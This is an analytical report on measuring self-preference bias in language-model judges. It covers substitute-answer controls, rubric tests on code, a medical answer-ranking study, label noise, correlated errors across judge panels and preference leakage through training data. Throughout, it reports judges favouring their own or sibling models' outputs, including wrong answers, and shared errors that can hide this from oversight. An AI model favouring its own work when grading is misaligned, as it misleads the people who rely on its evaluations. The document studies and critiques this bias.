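A high undeserved rate can still come from incompetence alone, so Roytburg and colleagues use a three-step control that compares it with the judge's votes for other models' wrong answers.

1. They take a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer, averaged over both orders.
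2. They look for other models that got the same question wrong. They put each of these answers in the place of the judge's own, against the same correct answer, and record the probability again.
3. They subtract the average for the substitutes from the figure for the judge's own answer. The mean difference over all questions is the excess self-preference, and a paired t-test shows whether chance alone would plausibly produce a value that far above zero.

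For example, if a judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and two substitutes 0.50 and 0.44, which average 0.47, the excess on that question is 0.60 − 0.47 = 0.13.

Roytburg and colleagues tested 16 models on 37,448 pairs from nine datasets. Some of the datasets cover subjective tasks, for which other models supplied the labels. The table gives results for the checkable tasks they reused from Chen and colleagues.

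| Judge | Task | Cases | Vote probability for its own wrong answers | For the substitutes | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Code | 45 | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 145 | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
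| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 107 | 29.6% | 28.6% | 1.0 |

Without the control, a user could easily choose the wrong judge. On code, for example, Qwen2.5 72B has one of the lowest undeserved rates of the 11 judges but the highest excess. Across all datasets, about half of the judge-task combinations still show a statistically significant excess. On maths, only two of the 11 judges show one, compared with seven on MMLU.

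The control also weakens the evidence for a popular remedy, which is to have judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges cast fewer undeserved votes when they did this. For Qwen2.5 7B on maths, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. When Roytburg and colleagues measured the excess instead, reasoning had no consistent effect. With reasoning, the excess fell from 23.3 points to 9.7 for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, but rose from −2.8 points to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B on maths. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of runs contain very different numbers of cases. Reasoning may help a judge spot errors in general, which would lower the undeserved rate, without helping it more with its own errors than with those of other models.

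### What the 89.6% refers to

The paper's abstract and body contradict each other on its headline figure, and most of the bias remains only if the abstract's version is correct. According to the abstract, 51% of the earlier findings remain significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". According to the body, the judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and only 10.4% exceeds the control.

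The detailed results support the body's version of the 89.6% figure but do not support the abstract's. For each combination of judge and task, they give the percentage by which the control reduces the undeserved rate. The average reduction is 89.55% across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. The 28 combinations with a significant excess, out of all 54, account for only 54% of the summed undeserved rates, or 51% if larger sets of cases are given more weight.

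Even the correct version is easy to misread. Some of the reductions exceed 100%, because those judges preferred the substitutes to their own wrong answers. More importantly, the calculation counts the whole undeserved rate as the original bias. A judge that tossed a coin on every hard question would have an undeserved rate of 50% without any self-preference, so a large reduction is unsurprising. A large reduction can also leave a substantial bias. The control removes 69% of the rate for Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, but that judge still gives its own wrong answers 1.45 times the vote probability it gives other models' wrong answers.

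### How well do the substitutes match?

The method depends on the substitute being about as bad as the answer it replaces, but on these tasks the checker establishes only that both are wrong. A solution with a slip in its last line is more persuasive than nonsense, and strong models' wrong answers are probably more often of the persuasive kind. If a strong judge's substitutes come from weaker models, the control will overstate the judge's excess. A weak judge may face substitutes that are better than its own answers, which would push its excess below zero. The results somewhat fit this pattern. Qwen2.5 72B has a clear positive excess on all three tasks, while Llama 3.2 3B has a negative one on all three, down to −12.6 points on MMLU. Poor matching could therefore make self-preference appear to rise with model size.

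Roytburg and colleagues anticipated this objection. They compared how often each judge's answers beat the opponent's with how often the substitute models' answers did, and found that the two rates were close, with a correlation of 0.85. So on average, the substitutes don't come from better or worse models than the judges. But this is weak evidence about whether two particular wrong answers are equally bad. They also found that the number of substitutes per question made no difference, and that leaving out substitutes that belonged to the judge's own model family changed little.

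Their best defence is two stricter comparisons. In one, they kept only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge, so only the reasoning and wording differed. In the other, they used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the excess in points, averaged over maths, MMLU and code, for seven of the 11 judges.

| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two most similar models |
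|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | 3.2 |

Roytburg and colleagues write that only two judges change sign under the stricter comparisons, but their table shows four, the last four in the list above. Three of these were close to zero to begin with, so their change of sign means little. Uncertainty about the size of the excess is a bigger problem. Llama 3.3 70B's excess ranges from 2 to 13 points depending on the substitutes, and Qwen2.5 32B's excess of 3.9 points is no larger than its standard error. The excess of Qwen2.5 72B shrinks by more than a third but stays at least two standard errors above zero. The defence establishes that some large judges favour their own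 wrong answers, but not by how much.

Matching on the final answer also controls for repeated misunderstanding. A judge that misunderstood a question when answering it will probably misunderstand it again when judging. Its own wrong answer will then look right, while a different wrong answer from another model will look wrong. This would produce an excess even if the judge responded only to an answer's content, not its origin. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check answers to questions about medical images, found that the models accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and that on average this preference was stronger for wrong answers than for correct ones. Repeated misunderstanding would produce such a difference, because correct answers agree with one another and wrong ones often don't. It can't explain why some models favoured even their own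 correct answers.

Roytburg and colleagues also argue from entropy, a measure of how undecided a vote is. A judge's entropy on its own wrong answers correlates at 0.85 with its entropy on the substitutes, which they take as a sign that favouritism doesn't drive the uncertainty. This is weaker evidence than the control, because entropy is the same for a 60% vote in favour of an answer as for a 40% vote. A judge could therefore favour its own answers by 20 points without any difference in entropy.

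### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether a model resists valid corrections to its own work. The study used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction. The researchers then generated small edits and kept one that fixed the fault without breaking anything else, according to the official checker.

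Two models decided whether to accept the edit. The author model did so in the same conversation in which it had written the draft. An outside judge from a different model family saw the text described only as "a draft response". Neither was told that a program had verified the edit. Unlike the attributed poems and abstracts in Anthropic's tests, the draft was the author model's own work.

Guey and Bougault tested four mid-sized models on 85 drafts the models had written. The models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts, and the outside judges rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the study found no sign that models defend their own drafts. A smaller pilot with 27 drafts and two models had found a difference of exactly zero.

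The comparison is not clean enough to rule out a defensive bias of more than about 3 points, although the interval does so at face value. The authoring models' rejection rates were all between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the outside judges' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Llama 3.3 70B looks remarkably open to correction, with a gap of −28.2 points, mainly because the models that judged its drafts were strict. Strict outside judges push the gap down and could hide a real bias in the authoring models. The researchers point out that having every other model judge every draft would reduce the problem. They claim only that the effect is weak or absent, and they put the limit of what the study could detect at about 13 points.

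The models that wrote the drafts gave a reason for each of their 39 rejections, and in 38 cases it was a supposed flaw in the edit rather than a preference for the original. That doesn't rule out bias, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision. The question also differs from the one Chen and colleagues asked, because accepting a small repair leaves most of the draft in place, whereas voting for an opponent means rejecting the whole answer.

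### Bias under checkable criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reaches a less reassuring conclusion, partly with the same benchmark. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models judge one another's outputs against a rubric, a list of criteria that an output either meets or fails. For IFEval, the criteria were the instructions in the prompt. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criteria were 5,685 tests covering 177 of the problems, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass each test.

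The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own outputs by its average rate for outputs from models in other families. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models' outputs gets a ratio of 1, however lenient it is.

| Judge | Ratio on IFEval (95% interval) | Ratio on LiveCodeBench (95% interval) |
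|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 1.30 (0.81 to 1.85) | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.32) | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14) | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.08) |

The two studies differ little on IFEval. Eleven of the 12 ratios are above 1, but only those for Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B differ significantly from 1. The strong evidence comes from code, where most judges passed their own failing code more often than failing code from unrelated models.

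GPT-5's ratio of 20 needs careful interpretation because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it made few mistakes of any kind. The ratio could mean that it wrongly passed 40% of its own failures and 2% of the others, or 4% and 0.2%, which would affect a ranking very differently. Strong models also fail in less obvious ways, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, and the easiest group contained no cases from which to calculate one. GPT-oss 120B's ratio was only 1.13 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect for these two judges, but a large part remains for GPT-5.

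Some of the remainder could come from GPT-5 misreading a problem the same way twice, first when it wrote the program and again when it predicted the test result. Grouping by difficulty doesn't remove this effect. Neither does a further comparison in the paper that uses only criteria failed by both GPT-5 and one other model, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

Other results in the study do suggest that the source of a text matters. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges to guess which outputs were their own. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. Recognition was not randomised, so the recognised programs may also have differed in other ways, such as length or coding style.

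Bias on IFEval was also much stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they checked one output against a rubric. This may partly explain why Guey and Bougault, whose judges saw only one draft at a time, found so little bias. More reasoning did not reduce the bias. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was about the same at every effort setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was higher at all three explicit settings than at its default, though with wide margins of error. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. The ratio stayed above 1 partly because the judges tended to mark the same failed criteria as passed.

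### The informative cases run out

Excess self-preference can be measured only in cases where the judge and some other model get a question wrong and an opponent gets it right. Such cases are rarer for better judges. Among the 500 maths problems, Roytburg and colleagues found 144 for Llama 3.2 3B and only 20 for Qwen2.5 72B. That was enough to detect an excess of 20 points, but one of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and more capable models will leave even fewer cases on the same questions.

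Harder questions help only up to a point, because when nearly every model fails a question, there is seldom a correct answer to compare with the judge's wrong one. Researchers can also provoke mistakes. Guey and Bougault chose mid-sized models because the strongest ones make too few errors on IFEval, and they told the models to rush some of the drafts. A rushed draft is still the model's own, but its mistakes may be cruder than the model's usual ones, and a judge may admit them more readily.

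The larger difficulty is that people mostly need model judges for work that a program cannot mark, such as essays, summaries, advice and the conduct of AI agents. Chen and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to such tasks, because the likely causes, such as a preference for familiar phrasing, come from the model rather than the task. They add that many open-ended tasks contain checkable parts, such as the factual claims in an essay. Both points make it plausible that self-preference exists on these tasks, but neither shows how large it is. Results from Roytburg and colleagues suggest that its size changes with the task. Their control removed 99% of the undeserved rate on maths but only 68% on a test of truthfulness, where a panel of other models, rather than a checker, had decided which answer was better.

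## Tests with human or model judges as the standard of quality

When no program can mark the answers, the standard of quality has to come from people or other models. Both make mistakes, and both prefer some kinds of answer to others. Depending on their direction, these errors and preferences can make the judge being tested falsely appear to favour its own output, or can hide a real preference for it.

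### Gold judgments from outside models

The cheapest standard of quality is a group of models from other companies. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) paired open-weight models and had each model judge both its own answers and its partner's. (This is a different team from Chen, Wei and colleagues, who ran the maths and coding tests in the previous section.) Three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, judged the same answers, and their combined verdict served as the "gold judgment". The DBG score measures bias as the share of wins a judge gives itself minus the share the gold judgment gives it.

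Subtracting the gold judgment can change which model appears biased. On AlpacaEval, the gold judgment gave Qwen2.5 72B 54.5% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen gave itself 52.3%, and the Llama judge gave Qwen 50.0%. By the gold standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5, although comparing only the two models' judgments would make Qwen look slightly biased.

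Chen, Wang and colleagues also report that larger models are less biased. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B only 2.1. But the 0.5B model can hardly judge at all. If the gold judgment gave it 5% of the wins and it chose winners by coin toss, it would give itself about 50% and score 45 points without any favouritism. The trend may therefore show mostly that larger models judge better. Roytburg and colleagues' substitute answers could separate the two explanations, but the DBG score has no such control.

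To check the gold judgment, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a large Llama model and one from a small one. The large model won 63% of pairs by the human judgments and 66% by the gold judgment. On individual pairs, the two agreed only 74% of the time, and chance alone would produce about 54% agreement at those win rates. The disagreements mostly cancelled out in the total, so the gold judgment is adequate for estimating an overall win rate but much less reliable for identifying which particular answers were inferior.

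### Adjusting for outside scores

Scores are harder to subtract than win rates, because one judge's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. *Play Favorites* deals with this by fitting a regression to each judge's scores:

judge's score = leniency + β × outside score + γ × own + λ × family + criterion + error

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the outside scores. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model in its family did. The self-preference, γ, is the number of points the judge adds when it wrote the answer. In an example from the paper, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so the judge gives an answer of quality 0.5 a score of 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

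For the outside scores, three trained people rated each of 5,364 answers by nine models on criteria such as completeness and faithfulness. The biases were small in absolute terms, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Noise in the outside scores can produce a false finding of self-preference. Suppose an unbiased judge's own answers are 0.2 points better than the rest. If the raters are noisy, their scores predict the judge's scores only loosely, and β might come out at 0.5 instead of 1. The regression then attributes only 0.1 points of the advantage to quality and the other 0.1 to self-preference. The raters' agreement in this study was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but this is weaker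 evidence of reliability when most scores are high. Averaging three raters' scores helps, though by the standard formula it raises a reliability of 0.28 only to about 0.54.

An error of this kind would make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak models biased against themselves. The published results partly fit this pattern, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive estimates and Llama 3 8B a negative one. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the results, because the estimates changed little when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from other models. Llama 3 8B's estimate was also most negative for faithfulness, where the human raters saw almost no difference between models.

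### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid the adjustment by comparing only answers that are about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same task counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

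Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own both times. For a baseline, they took pairs of equally good answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target in both orders. The bias is the first rate minus the baseline.

| Judge | Picks its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Bias, in points |
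|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 judges, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself, although Pombal and colleagues found that it passed its own failing code more readily than failing code from unrelated models.

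Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general tastes in style and length, contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them in its own answers will pick its own answer over an equally good one in plain prose. In the baseline, the target is an arbitrary member of the pair, so the same taste helps it about as often as it hurts it, and the effects cancel out. The baseline mostly measures consistency. If a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 80% of pairs, the target should win about 40% of pairs. Llama 3.2 3B's baseline of 0.7% means that it contradicted itself on nearly every pair, so its bias of zero is not evidence of fairness. Having other judges compare the same pairs would show whether an answer appealed only to its author.

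The pairs are also less equal than they look. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, twice the margin the researchers allowed. When a strong model's answer gets the same noisy score as a weak model's, the strong model's answer is more likely to have been underrated, so a judge may be right to prefer it. Three experts grouped answers of similar quality in a set of deliberately close cases, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable but leaves about a fifth of the labels in dispute.

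The paper's breakdown by task type is unreliable. For one Qwen3 model, it reports an overall bias of 12.4 points, but a bias of at least 33.6 points for each of the three task types that together made up 86% of the questions. The bias on the remaining questions would have to be below −100 points to produce that overall figure.

### The Stanford medical study

Researchers can keep one answer fixed and change the judge, instead of looking for equal answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, did this with two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line. It used 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked on the OpenEvidence platform.

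All eight models answered every question. Each judge then saw the eight answers to a question in random order, without the models' names. It scored them on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst without ties. In a second test, the models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient. The judges ranked these conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Including two smaller checks, the study collected 13,760 judgments.

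The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank the seven outside judges give an answer minus the rank its own author gives it. If the outside judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the bias is +2. On the physicians' questions, the bias averaged +1.22 positions across all judges (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all eight judges | Answer Rank Bias (95% interval) |
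|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 (2.84 to 3.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 (2.12 to 2.33) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 (1.16 to 1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 (0.92 to 1.02) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 (0.61 to 0.85) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 (0.58 to 0.79) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 (0.53 to 0.76) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 (0.23 to 0.42) |

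The range from +0.32 to +2.94 matters as much as the average. The published figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges ranked them about 4.7. The bias also did not depend on how good a model's answers were. The Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

The bias persisted in several checks. When the researchers removed the five criteria and asked only for a ranking, the average bias on a sample of 100 questions was +1.26. Naming the model that wrote each answer barely changed it. The bias was positive in every medical specialty, from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, differences no larger than chance would produce. In the consultations it was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, with no clear effect of conversation length. Judges preferred longer answers, and doubling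 an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. But a preference for length shared by all judges can't explain the bias, because the bias compares how the model that wrote an answer and the outside judges rank that same answer.

#### How far do judges really raise their own answers?

The lift is slightly smaller than the +1.22 figure. A judge that moves its own answer up *d* places pushes *d* other answers down one place each, or *d*/7 places per answer on average. If all eight judges do this, each answer gains *d* places from its author and loses *d*/7 in the average of the other seven judges' rankings. Answer Rank Bias is then *d* + *d*/7 = 8*d*/7, so a bias of 1.22 corresponds to a lift of about 1.07 places.

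This correction is this report's own calculation, not the study's. It assumes that every judge raises its own answer by the same amount, and that other disagreements between judges are unrelated to who wrote the answer. The first assumption is clearly false, but the average doesn't depend on it. Without favouritism, the eight judges' ranks for their own answers should average 4.5, the middle of the list. The published win rates imply an average of 3.43, again 1.07 places better.

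The correction is not valid for individual judges. The judges as a group ranked Claude Opus 5's answers highest, and Opus 5 almost always ranked them first itself, so it had little room to raise them. Part of its +0.97 comes from other judges ranking their own answers above Opus 5's, which lowered its outside average.

#### Own model or own company?

Judges also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other companies did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate family preference. The two pooled figures can be used to estimate that preference separately, again by this report's own arithmetic. Let *s* be the number of positions an answer gains when its author judges it, and *f* the number it gains when the author's sibling model does, both relative to judges from other companies. If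 the family figure weights both equally, (*s* + *f*)/2 = 1.27. The sibling is one of the seven outside judges in Answer Rank Bias, so *s* − *f*/7 = 1.22. Together these give an *s* of about 1.39 and an *f* of about 1.16.

On this estimate, a judge favoured its sibling's answers more than 80% as much as its own. Most of the effect would then come from something the two models share, such as a style of answering or criteria for good medical advice.

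#### What only physicians can settle

Ansari and colleagues write that differences in answer quality cancel out because every judge ranks the same answer. However, this doesn't remove differences in the judges' ability to assess that answer. If GPT-5.6 Sol knows the right treatment for a condition and the other models don't, it will write the right answer and then rank it first, while the others rank it fifth. The rankings would be the same if Sol's answer were wrong and Sol mistakenly ranked it first. Physicians could tell the two cases apart, but the September 2026 paper says that blinded physician review "remains incomplete", and no results appear to have been published by early October.

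The study therefore establishes that current models rank their own medical answers higher than other models rank them, but not how much of that difference is due to self-preference. Each model answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers only once per condition, so the study doesn't measure how much the results would vary on a rerun.

### How wrong labels distort the undeserved rate

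When the anchor labels each answer as better or worse, even random mistakes can produce a large false result. For example, a judge's own answer might be truly worse in 400 of 1,000 pairs and truly better in the other 600. The judge picks its own answer in 20% of the truly worse cases and 90% of the truly better ones. An autorater labels the pairs and gets 15% of them wrong, regardless of which answer the judge chose.

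| True state | Labelled "own answer worse" | Judge picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer worse | 340 of 400 | 68 |
| Own answer better | 90 of 600 | 81 |
| Total labelled worse | 430 | 149 |

The measured undeserved rate is 149 out of 430, or 34.7%, instead of the true 20%. More than half of the votes counted as undeserved were correct votes on mislabelled pairs. The distortion is large because the judge nearly always picks its own answer when that answer is better, so each mislabelled pair is very likely to be wrongly counted as an undeserved vote.

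Comparing the judge's answers with substitutes removes this error only if the substitutes are mislabelled just as often. Suppose the substitutes come from a weaker model whose answers are truly worse in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge treats them as it treats its own. The autorater would label 640 of them worse, and the judge would pick about 160 of those, or 24.9%. The comparison would show an excess self-preference of almost 10 points, even though the judge has none. Stronger judges are more exposed to this error because more of their answers labelled worse are actually good.

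Researchers can recover the true figures if they know the anchor's error rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect to unrelated ones and lower the measured rate. In the example, the judge wrongly picks its own answer 80 times and wrongly rejects it 60 times. If the autorater shares as many of these mistakes as its 150 errors allow, the judge picks its own answer in only 50 of the 430 pairs where the autorater labels that answer worse. The measured rate is then 11.6%, which understates the true rate by nearly half.

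### Why panels from several companies help, and what they miss

An anchor from the judge's own company is the worst choice, because the two models are especially likely to share preferences and errors. Using anchors from several companies also prevents any single model's quirks from deciding the labels.

How much a mixed panel helps depends on how often its members err together. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

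*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. More judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together.

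Using judges from different companies reduces the correlation between them in some studies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, reports a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found almost no gain among leading models, with a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged about 92% of pairs correctly, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

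Accuracy seems to be part of the reason models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. A panel of the best models may therefore be the most accurate standard available and still share many of its mistakes with the judge being tested.

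A majority vote can't correct errors that most of the judges share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Adding weaker judges brings in different errors but doesn't always improve the labels. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, up from 90.0%, but the three leading models from different companies had reached 93.3% without the others.

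Using a panel of models as the standard of quality can hide self-preference if most models share the same taste. If GPT, Claude and Gemini models all overrate confident, well-formatted answers, for example, the panel will label such answers as better, and a judge's undeserved votes for its own confident answers will count as deserved. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Knowing which company made each model gives only a rough idea of how similar their answers will be.

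Training data can also link models across companies. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen, on each model's answers. The same three large models judged the trained copies.

GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the student models trained on its own answers. The Mistral students' win rates from the related judge were on average 23.6% higher than the mean of both judges' win rates. If that mean were 50%, the related judge would give its student about 62% and the other judge about 38%. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues also found that the effect grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model.

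No student came from the same company as its judge, so a rule that only required different companies would have allowed these judges. Developers rarely disclose which models produced their training data, so researchers can't rule out such links by reading documentation. They can look for them by leaving out one panel member at a time and checking whether the result changes, but this won't work if every member shares the link.

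### People as the anchor

People didn't learn to write from a model's answers, so their errors are more independent of the judge's. On the questions Kohli used, the same measure of independence was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This doesn't make human labels correct, and their usefulness depends on who gives them.

Human judges first need expertise in the subject. A trained annotator can tell whether a summary leaves out half the article, but not whether a drug dose is safe for a patient with kidney disease. On specialist questions, raters without the relevant expertise have to go by fluency and confidence, and language models' answers have plenty of both. A panel of models may then be the better standard, even though its members share errors.

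Experts disagree too, sometimes for good reasons. One physician may prefer a short answer that a colleague can act on at once, while another may want every exception listed. A majority vote reduces this split to a single label and hides that neither answer was clearly worse. Researchers can keep the individual votes and report results separately for pairs on which raters agreed. Those pairs have cleaner labels, but they exclude the close cases where a small bias is most likely to change the verdict.

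Human raters also have tastes in length and style. In *Play Favorites*, judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association nearly vanished once the researchers accounted for the human scores, so people and models rewarded length to about the same degree. This is fine if the extra length was useful, but if it was padding, the human scores share the judges' bias and can't reveal it. Where people and models differ in how they score length or style, the regression can overstate or understate self-preference. For example, a judge that scores long answers higher than people do will seem to favour itself if it writes long answers.

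Human ratings cost much more than model ratings. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers. They estimate that three human ratings of each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, at two to three minutes per rating and $25 an hour. At the same speed, three ratings for each of the 4,960 medical answers in the Stanford study would take 500 to 740 hours, which would cost $74,000 to $112,000 with physicians at an illustrative $150 an hour. Checking a long clinical answer properly would probably take more than three minutes.

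### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

Researchers can combine the two kinds of anchor by having an autorater label everything and people label a random sample. The sample shows how far the autorater is off on average, and the researchers subtract that error from the full result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science*, in 2023, and papers on model judges such as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) cite it. With *N* items that only the autorater labels and *n* items that both label, the formula is

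estimate = average autorater label over the *N* items + average of (human label − autorater label) over the *n* items

In the example of the mislabelled pairs, the autorater labels the judge's own answer as worse in 43% of pairs. Suppose it labels 10,000 such pairs, and people and the autorater both label another 1,000. In those 1,000, people label the judge's answer as worse in 40% of pairs and the autorater does so in 43%. The correction is −3 points, so the estimate is 43 − 3 = 40%.

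The undeserved rate is a ratio, so its numerator and denominator both need correcting. The numerator is the share of all pairs in which the judge picked its own answer even though it was worse. This share is 14.9% by the autorater's labels and 8.0% by the human labels, a correction of −6.9 points. Dividing 8.0 by the corrected denominator, 40, gives the true rate of 20%. Real samples would scatter around these values.

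The method removes the bias in the labels even if the autorater is poor, but a poor autorater saves little human work. In this example, the 1,000 human labels alone would give the undeserved rate with a standard error of about 2.0 points. With the formula above it would be 2.1, slightly worse, because the autorater's mistakes add noise. A later version of the method gives the autorater less weight:

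estimate = human average over the *n* items + *w* × (autorater average over the *N* items − autorater average over the *n* items)

A weight *w* of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the autorater. With the best weight, here about 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 1,700 pairs. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This limit usually applies to tests of the newest models, because no clearly better model exists to label their answers.

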